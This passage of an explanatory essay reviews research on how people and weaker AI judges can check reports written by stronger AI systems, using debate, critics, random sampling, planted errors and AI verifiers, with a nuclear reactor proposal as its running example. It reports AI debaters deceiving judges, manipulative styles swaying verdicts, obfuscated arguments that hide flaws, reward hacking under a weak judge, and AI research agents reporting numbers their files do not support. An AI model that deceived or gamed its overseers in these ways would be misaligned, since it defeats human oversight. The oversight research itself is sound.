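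5. The judge asked for another round or ended the debate, and the latest probabilities became the verdict.

The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. One who continued twice and ended 90% sure would score −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Judges therefore did best by giving honest probabilities and stopping when another round would probably tell them little.

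In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge dealt with only one expert, who could write and quote twice as much per turn. The expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

Both methods are a kind of spot check. In the debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story. A random 3.5% would contain any particular sentence about one time in 29. Yet the judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, not far below the 92.5% that the researchers considered the practical maximum given that some questions were faulty. In consultancies, the judges saw more of the story, 5.8%, but were right only 74% of the time, so the amount of evidence seems to have mattered less than who chose it.

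Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had failed to use an important piece of evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before the debaters could respond to each other.

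Judges were also sometimes very sure of a wrong answer. They averaged −0.89 in debates, hardly better than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start, and −1.24 in consultancies.

Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 used fewer quotations than people did and often repeated them. It also defended wrong answers so badly that judges were right more often when it was assigned a wrong answer (87%) than when it was assigned the right one (74%).

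A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions from the same collection. For each argument, one model generated 16 versions and another model picked the most persuasive.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
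| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI experts were. With AI judges, more persuasive experts led to more accurate verdicts in debates, where an equally persuasive expert argued the other side, and less accurate verdicts in consultancies, where nobody did. A long report with a single author is closer to a consultancy.

These results depend on the quotation tool, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell. A similar tool could confirm that a sentence quoted in the reactor document appears in a licensing rule, but not that a fuel supplier will keep its promises.

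### Judges who can see the evidence

The judges in these experiments were missing a text that they could have understood. The engineer may have easy access to every source on neutron physics but understand too little of them for them to be much help.

In a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using AI models as judges. Debate did better on all nine. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, most judges also did better with a debate than with no help, though they did best when they could read the text themselves. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

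Consultancy is a weak benchmark if the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that other researchers have criticised this form of it for similar reasons. An AI system that writes a report normally argues for the answer it thinks is right, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at the cases in which the AI had defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges who heard only the consultant were about as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers, though they also rejected a few more right ones.

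In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed. Neither model had to defend a position it disagreed with. The researchers tried five combinations of models. In three, adding the critic made a weaker judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution and hardly more likely to reject a right one. In the other two, the critic had no effect.

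The successful combinations were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful ones, the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to report the disagreement without settling it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and that they can't fully separate these two conditions from general ability. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

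### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already had beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it before and after hearing from AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. People with mainstream views did worst when a consultant argued against their beliefs, with accuracy falling from 65.5% to 52.6%.

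In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics and gave the judges no verified quotations. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific point. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

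The 16-point gain is a real improvement, but it probably overstates how well the judges could recognise the truth. A group that starts at 41.3% accuracy would rise to 50% if everyone ignored their first opinion and tossed a coin, so more than half of the gain could have come from judges simply doubting what they had believed. The final 57.6% is also far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' debates. The tasks differ in several ways, but the lack of verified evidence may be part of the reason. Judges' confidence was also a weaker guide to whether they were right. In a pooled sample from two of the experiments, judges who were at least 75% sure were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in Khan and colleagues' debates.

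One of the five experiments resembles using a familiar section to judge an unfamiliar one. People read a debate on one point and then answered a question about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. For example, someone might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. 58.4% chose the right answer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the debate may not have helped with the second point.

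Combining several judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. AI judges, which were assigned no beliefs in this comparison, gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be chance.

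### Biases of debate judges

An opponent can answer a bad argument, but the judge may still respond to how it is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect.

For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative style, for a total of 68. The four styles were:

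- anchoring, which uses early information to colour what comes later
- verbosity
- logical fallacies
- unnecessary jargon.

They applied each style to the truthful side in half of the debates and to the false side in the other half, and left the opposing debater's speeches unchanged. Then 369 people each judged one debate.

The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between how often judges chose the first speaker when that speaker was manipulative (67%) and when the opponent was (50%). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, because fewer people had judged each style.

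Only 30% of participants correctly said which side was using a manipulative style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But in both cases, better judges may have been more likely to notice the manipulation or the evidence.

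The 8.6 points measure the effect of hand-picked manipulations. Liu and colleagues tried every debate on six AI models, kept it only if the manipulation swayed at least one of them and put off none, and generated a replacement if it failed. The verbose side also had an extra supporting reason, which a judge could fairly count in its favour. The researchers told the models which styles to use, so the experiment doesn't show how often AI debaters would adopt them unprompted.

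Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. All the debates on any one story used the same speaking order, so this comparison is between two stories and two others. The researchers attribute the difference to speaking order, but one pair of stories may just have been harder to solve. Research on fluency gives other reasons to expect style to influence a judge, but here the influence persisted even after an opponent replied.

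### Who chooses the claim to check

Despite these weaknesses, debate has one large advantage over the engineer's spot check. An opponent who wants to win will look for the weakest claim in the document, whatever its subject, and point the judge to it. A reader working alone starts with the most familiar claims, which may be neither weak nor important.

A good opponent can also reduce a dispute to something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system (the author) writes a large change to a program, and another (the critic) says that a certain function will return the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step. The critic objects to one step, which relies on code from a shared library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that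 the company is running a different version from the one documented. A person can now settle the argument by looking up a version number, without reading the rest of the program.

A dispute about fuel supply might similarly depend on whether the date in a contract is 2029 or 2035. The engineer could check that without knowing anything about uranium enrichment.

If an opponent finds the document's one fatal flaw half the time, and the engineer accepts a correct objection 80% of the time, the chance of catching the flaw is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The engineer would catch it only 12% of the time by checking the two familiar sections with a detection rate of 60%. The 80% may be optimistic, because the DeepFact specialists who were good at ruling on an AI verifier's evidence were working in their own fields. An engineer who accepts every objection about nuclear fuel would catch more flaws but would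 also reject many sound documents.

### Obfuscated arguments

The opponent can't point to the weakest claim without knowing which one it is. Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument so long that neither side could find the mistake, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

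Their simplest example uses prime numbers. Take 8,051, which is 83 × 97. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and supports this with nine smaller claims: it has no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 90. These ranges are enough because any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 90. Only the last of the nine claims is false, since 83 lies between 81 and 90.

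Anyone with a calculator can find that mistake. But no published method could factor a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A quick test can still show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the claims must be false but can only guess which. When the honest debater picks a range to challenge, the dishonest one divides it into smaller ranges, and the debate almost always ends at a true claim.

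The judge would see much the same thing if the argument were sound. One debater would say there was probably no mistake, the other would say there was probably one somewhere, and every step the judge looked at would be correct. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this trick with factors. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and found no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. Some honest arguments required judges to be at least 99% sure of a single step, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

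The reactor document could contain something like this by accident. Suppose its total for 300 items is half of what every comparable project has cost. The engineer can be fairly sure the total is wrong, but each item looks reasonable, and an opponent who attacks any one of them will probably lose.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would also find the flaw in an argument. The argument therefore has to be short, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. A long chain of claims meets neither condition, however clever the debaters are.

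### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer asking the opponent to find the mistake. In their method, a prover breaks the main claim into a few smaller ones, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true and that all are true together. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and marks the estimator's probability as too high or too low. The two repeat these steps on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. At each stage, the prover gains only by identifying a real error in the estimator's probabilities, and gains more for a larger error.

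Suppose the prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator assigns each claim a 10% chance of being false. Since the argument needs all ten claims, this amounts to judging that the argument fails. The prover must then pick a claim and show that its estimated probability is wrong. It will most likely pick a true claim, which the estimator gave a 90% chance of being true, so the error is only ten points. If the prover repeats the trick on that claim, the next error is at most one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

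Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, do this against any dishonest prover with not much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can win only if it knows the answers to the smaller claims it relies on and the argument is stable.

Stability means that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with a probability of no more than

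$$\rho \times \varepsilon$$

for some reasonably small number ρ. Take the chain of 30 claims that the reactor proposal needed. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chain could fail up to 30% of the time, when no two errors occur together, so ρ is 30. For the three independent reasons with ten claims each, ρ is 10, because in the worst case an error in one reason always comes with errors in the other two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own example is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works. If two-thirds of them do, flaws would have to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

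An honest prover's guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where d is the number of levels in the breakdown. With two levels, this is 1/64 when ρ is 4 and 1/27,000 when ρ is 30. The method therefore favours arguments that rest on many partly redundant pieces of evidence. The estimator can defeat a correct argument that is too delicate. The authors consider this the safer mistake, since the method can't tell true delicate arguments from false ones.

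The definition of stability was hard to get right, and this led to an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, which three of its authors found and fixed. The theorem applies to AI systems trained until neither can do better, and it takes the person's final judgment as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the last assumption for a different kind of exchange, in which a person checks the claims of a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. Someone has to measure both rates for each use, and few readers know either rate for themselves.

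### Training on work that people can check

Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough for debate to verify. People would then have to trust what a model has learned in training. A developer might reward a model for accuracy on claims that people can check, and hope that it becomes equally accurate on claims they can't. After finding no errors in the grid section, the engineer similarly hopes that the other sections are as accurate, but can't influence whether they are.

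Researchers can test the developer's hope in two ways. In easy-to-hard experiments, they train a model on problems that people can mark and test it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld. If training on engineers' marks for grid claims made a model more accurate about nuclear fuel, as judged by fuel specialists who had no part in the training, that would be good evidence that care carries over between subjects. In weak-to-strong experiments, a weaker model supplies the marks, and researchers check whether the stronger model trained on them ends up better than the weaker one. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Burns and colleagues as showing that weak supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities.

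In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a smaller model, which could solve only about 67% of the test problems itself. When this judge saw only the model's solutions, training raised its approval without raising correctness. With debate, the judge also saw a critic's objections, and its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

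| Training signal | Highest accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The student outperformed its teacher with or without the critic. The two-point gain is modest, and the researchers attach more importance to how accuracy changed as training continued. It stayed near its peak with the critic but fell with the judge alone. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

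This experiment provides less evidence about whether results carry over from checkable to uncheckable work. The researchers chose mathematics because they could check the answers, and they split one collection of problems at random into a training half and a test half. The test problems were new to the model, but they were on the same subject as the training problems and no harder. The earlier DeepMind paper, from 2024, listed the move from easy to hard tasks as one topic for future work on debate. Elasky and colleagues likewise call it a hypothesis that their results with critics would extend to subjects where no program can check the answer.

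## Checks that reach the unfamiliar sections

The engineer can choose which claims in the reactor document to check and who checks them, but can't retrain the AI system that wrote it. The engineer can check the eight unfamiliar sections in several ways, though most need help from other people or another AI system.

### Essential claims

The engineer first lists the essential claims, which are the ones that must be true for the recommendation to build the reactors to hold. The list would include claims about cost, licensing time and fuel supply. Someone then checks every claim on it.

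Authors often surround such claims with illustrations that don't matter much. In *Epistemic Legibility*, an essay on writing that is easy to check, Van Nostrand suggests telling them apart by asking how the author would react to learning that a point was false. The point is evidence if the author would change their mind, and only an example if they would offer other cases instead. She says one mistake in her early spot checks was putting too much effort into disproving examples.

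Most of the list will be outside the engineer's field. Answering one narrow question takes a specialist much less time than reading a section, and someone who buys nuclear fuel for a living may know at once whether a named company can make the type these reactors need. If each specialist finds 60% of errors, there is a 60% chance of finding a single fatal flaw on the list, compared with 12% when the engineer checks only the two familiar sections.

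But the list can be incomplete. The recommendation may depend on an unstated assumption, such as that demand for electricity will keep growing. The engineer may also know too little about nuclear fuel to see that a seemingly minor claim is essential. It helps to ask each specialist what else would have to be true for the plan to work.

### Random claims from every section

The engineer numbers the remaining claims and has a computer draw some at random from each section. The text has to be final before the draw. An author who knew which claims the engineer would check could correct only those, and the sample would then seem more accurate than the document as a whole.

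The engineer can check more claims from sections that seem risky, as long as they estimate each section's errors separately, as in the cardiology study. Suppose they check 10 of the 40 fuel claims and 4 of the 40 claims about the history of nuclear power. Each fuel error they find then represents four errors in its section, and each history error represents ten. If they find three fuel errors and no history errors, they would estimate 12 errors among the 80 claims, or 15%, whereas pooling the 14 checked claims would give 21%.

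In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used weights of this kind. They took 256 numbers from papers by AI research agents, which run their own experiments, and tried to trace each one to the agent's files. Of the 53 numbers that lacked support, 47 (89%) appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The sample contained too many numbers that an automatic checker had already approved, and weighting to correct for this lowered the share to 81%.

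Most of the sampled claims will take a specialist or a long search to check, and the engineer should record any that nobody settles as unsettled. Even if every sampled claim is settled, a few per section can reveal only a very bad section, as the rule of three showed.

### Planted errors

A clean result means little if the engineer misses most errors. To estimate how many the engineer catches, a colleague can plant errors in 20 sentences, keep a list of the changes and mix the altered sentences in with the claims to be checked. If the engineer catches 12, their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Finding six real errors at that rate suggests there are about ten in the text they checked, though the uncertainty in the detection rate alone makes anything from 7 to 17 plausible.

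Planting errors takes much less expertise than finding them. Huang and colleagues point out that they only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is easier than judging an open question. They based the changes on mistakes AI systems had made, such as reversing cause and effect.

The measured rate becomes less reliable the more the planted errors differ from real ones. If the colleague changes 400 megawatts to 4,000, the engineer will catch it and overestimate their ability to catch real errors. People who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual. Planted errors take up checking time too, and someone has to remove them all before the document is passed on.

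### Pólya's estimate

Two checkers can estimate how many errors they have both missed, without planting any. The mathematician George Pólya published the method in 1976. Suppose two people independently read the same sections. The first finds 12 errors, including 6 of the 10 that the second finds, which suggests that the first catches about 60% of errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are 20 in all. Together they found 16 different errors, so they both missed about 4.

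In general, let e be the unknown number of errors, and p and q the two detection rates. The first checker finds a ≈ pe errors and the second b ≈ qe. If they work independently, they have c ≈ pqe in common, and therefore

$$\frac{ab}{c} \approx \frac{pe \times qe}{pqe} = e$$

Subtracting the a + b − c errors already found leaves

$$\text{errors still unseen} \approx \frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}$$

According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Deming and Chandra Sekhar published the same estimate in 1949, before Pólya's article, and demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths. If the two checkers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero. Ralph Winter, a reader of Pólya's article, proposed dividing by c + 1 instead, which would give 3.4 unseen errors in the example.

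With 20 errors and these detection rates, chance alone will typically put the estimate off by three or four. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) proved a limit on how far off the estimate is likely to be, but the limit is very conservative. At detection rates of 60% and 50%, it guarantees a 95% chance of coming within 50% of the true number only once the text contains about 4,100 errors.

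Chance is a smaller problem than shared blind spots. Suppose ten errors are easy, so that each checker has a 90% chance of finding any one of them, and another ten are hard, with a 10% chance. Each checker will find about ten errors, with about eight in common. Pólya's formula then gives a total of 12 and suggests that less than one error remains, when there are really eight. If $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the average detection rates, the formula gives roughly

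$$e \times \frac{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \text{cov}}$$

where cov is the covariance, across errors, between the two checkers' chances of finding them. It is positive when both find the same errors hard, and the estimate is then too low. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* gives the same warning to people designing checks for digitised books. Errors that neither checker could ever find don't affect the counts at all, so 12, 10 and 6 are just as likely in a text with 20 detectable errors and 50 undetectable ones.

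In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) calculated how badly a related model fails because it treats all errors as equally easy to spot. Most readers notice "adn" more easily than a misspelling in the title of a German journal. In examples with an average detection rate of 90%, two readings left about twice as many errors as the model predicted, and four readings left 11 to 22 times as many. Tierney suggests grouping errors so that those in each group are about equally hard to find. The engineer and a colleague could apply Pólya's formula separately to wrong figures and wrong citations.

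The estimate can also be too high. If one checker looks mainly at figures and the other at citations, they will find few of the same errors even if they miss little. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two people rarely make the same one. If two of the first checker's 12 errors and one of the second's 10 turn out to be correct claims, the estimate falls from 20 to 15. The two should agree on which errors are real before calculating the estimate. For the eight unfamiliar sections, the engineer would need two specialists in each subject.

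### AI verifiers

An AI verifier can check every claim in the document. Huang and colleagues built one that reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant papers and queries each one for details. Its verdicts matched the audited benchmark on 87.2% of claims with GPT-5 and 83.4% with the older GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, or about $460 for a document with 400 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the agreement with the benchmark to 76.3%.

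Both models date from 2025. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer Anthropic model. For each number in an AI-written paper, they gave the model the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files. The model accepted 95% of the numbers that people had traced to the right result, but also 19 of the 53 (36%) that people couldn't trace. All 19 appeared in the files but described something else there.

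Suppose a verifier did as well on the reactor document, and 40 of the 400 claims were false. It would flag about 26 of the false claims, along with 18 true ones. At fifteen minutes each, someone could check those 44 claims in 11 hours. A random check of 80 claims would take 20 hours and find about eight errors at best. The verifier would still miss about 14 errors, many of which would sound right.

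Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a simpler, rule-based checker that uses no language model. It approved a number only if the words around it matched the right entry in the files and nearby decoy numbers matched less well. People judged 78 of the 85 numbers it approved to be traceable. However, it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a reader who treated "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong about most of them.

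Adding more AI verifiers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to each question. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. To find how many independent judges would be as informative, the researchers divide the number of judges by the design effect, the formula used earlier for claims in the same section. The three models are only as informative as 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges (five models with two prompting styles each) had an average correlation of 0.21 and are as informative as 3.5 independent judges.

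Correlated errors would also ruin Pólya's estimate. If two verifiers each found 64% of the 40 errors, and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, they would miss ten errors between them. Pólya's formula would suggest that they had missed fewer than one. (These figures come from two different tasks, so they only illustrate the size of the problem.)

The verifier may also make the same mistakes as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The first finding is a reason to choose a verifier from another developer, but doing so may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between Google's own models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors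 even between two different kinds of AI judge.

A writer and a verifier can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an AI assistant searched an archive for documents from 1920 and reported that there were exactly 20. The search had found 4,772 and listed only the first 20. Three AI verifiers rejected the answer when the search output clearly marked the list as incomplete, but their verdicts depended on how clear that output was. A verifier that runs its own search is more likely to notice such a problem.

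A citation check may confirm only that a source supports a claim, and the source may be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, says that no current benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage, and the reliability of the source.

A specialist may add more to an AI verifier than a second AI verifier would. In DeepFact's first audit, the specialists and the verifier were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden claims, close to the 15 expected if their mistakes were independent. That verifier was much weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold today.

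### Forecasts of what a check would find

A specialist who has time to check only a few claims can still influence how carefully other people assess the rest. In a 2019 experiment on LessWrong, Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's laws had favoured industry more than continental Europe's had. Forecasters predicted how accurate she would judge each claim to be after about 45 minutes of research. She then spent six hours investigating eight of the ten, drawn at random.

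The forecasters earned more if they improved on the group's combined prediction, and they didn't know which claims she would investigate, so they had a reason to take every claim seriously. The same incentive could work with 400 claims and only a few checks if the rewards are large enough.

*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that the combined predictions of one group, which included people with forecasting experience, did well, scoring on average about the same as someone who gives a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own first guesses, made in three minutes each, and the predictions of workers recruited online both scored about as badly as someone who gives a 5% chance to something that then happens.

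The method did not save money. For each dollar spent, the better group produced about 72% as much value as Van Nostrand did, and the online workers made the estimates worse. The organisers thought forecasts might still help as a first filter for hundreds of claims, settling the easy ones and identifying which need a senior researcher.

This was a small exploratory project, and its results may make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Van Nostrand read their comments before judging the claims, though the organisers had removed the predictions and opinions. The forecasters were also predicting her verdict, which might differ from the truth. If a fuel specialist tends to overlook a certain kind of error, forecasters will earn more by predicting that the specialist will overlook it.

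### Epistemic legibility

Checking is easier when a text shows how its author knows each thing. Van Nostrand calls this epistemic legibility and treats it as separate from being correct. "Historically, England was rich" is hard to dispute. A figure for English GDP in 1700 may well be wrong, but if the text gives the tax records it came from and the method used to interpret them, a critic knows where to start checking.

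The engineer can ask the AI system to rewrite each essential claim with a figure or range, a source and page number, and the step that leads from the source to the conclusion. "Fuel will be available in time" might become a claim about the delivery date in a particular contract, which the engineer could look up.

Important terms need definitions too. Van Nostrand expected James Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, to be the easiest book she had ever checked. But she found no definition of a state in its first three chapters, so she couldn't test the date it gave for the first one. In the reactor document, "approval" also needs a definition.

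Legibility takes time and can make a text dull, and an author can fake it. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that begin with precise, well-cited facts about the brain and end with vague promises of wellness. She also admits that she used to search for a belief she already held and link to the first article that agreed, so refuting the article would not necessarily have changed her mind. An AI system that looks for sources after writing its claims may do much the same.

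A genuine source may also contain the reported number as a measure of something else. In one of the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, an agent reported a multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum computing method, but the 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken. A test that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the untraceable numbers.

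Software could do some of this checking. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a button that compares a claim with the passage it cites, and a tool that traces a claim back through its chain of sources. It also proposes a tool that highlights misleading rhetoric, and estimates that running it on an hour's reading would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. That is too much for casual reading but could be worthwhile for a document that might lead a government to build reactors.

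### A plan for 80 checks

Suppose the engineer has a budget of 80 checks, each consisting of one person judging one claim. They could spend it all on the two familiar sections, or divide it like this:

| Checks | Use |
|---|---|
| 20 | Ten essential claims, each checked by two people |
| 30 | Three random claims from each section |
| 20 | Claims flagged by an AI verifier |
| 10 | Planted errors, one in each section |

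If the essential and flagged claims are spread evenly, each section gets eight checks. At fifteen minutes a check, the engineer spends four hours on the two familiar sections, and specialists spend two hours on each of the other eight. The total is still 20 hours, but the engineer has to find the specialists. Without them, the 80 checks could take several times as long.

To compare the two approaches, suppose that 40 of the 400 claims are false, that one fatal flaw is equally likely to be in any section, and that every checker finds 60% of the errors in their own field. Also suppose that the list of essential claims has an 80% chance of including the flaw, that the AI verifier performs as Opus 5.5 did, and that people accept 80% of its correct objections.

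| | All 80 checks in two familiar sections | Divided plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the fatal flaw | 12% | 48% to 67% |
| False claims found | about 5 | about 11 |
| Typical error in the estimated error rate | about 3 points | about 3 points |

The chance of catching the flaw is 67% if the two people checking each essential claim make independent mistakes, and 48% if they always miss the same things. Both figures depend heavily on how likely the list is to include the flaw. If that chance is only 50%, they fall to 42% and 30%, which are still well above 12%.

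The last row uses the earlier model, in which error rates vary by 3 points between documents and 6 between sections, and it ignores errors the checker misses. Under that model, checking 30 claims spread over ten sections predicts the document's overall error rate about as well as checking 80 claims from two sections. In practice the spread sample should do better, because the model assumes that the familiar sections are typical of the document, and they may not be.

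Ten planted errors are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If the checkers catch six, their detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The engineer can test the AI verifier more thoroughly, without using any of the budget, by planting 50 errors in a separate copy of the document. If it flags 32, its detection rate is probably between 49% and 77%.

The engineer should have the essential claims checked first. If the fuel specialists report that no supplier can make the fuel in time, the engineer can send the document back without using the other 60 checks.
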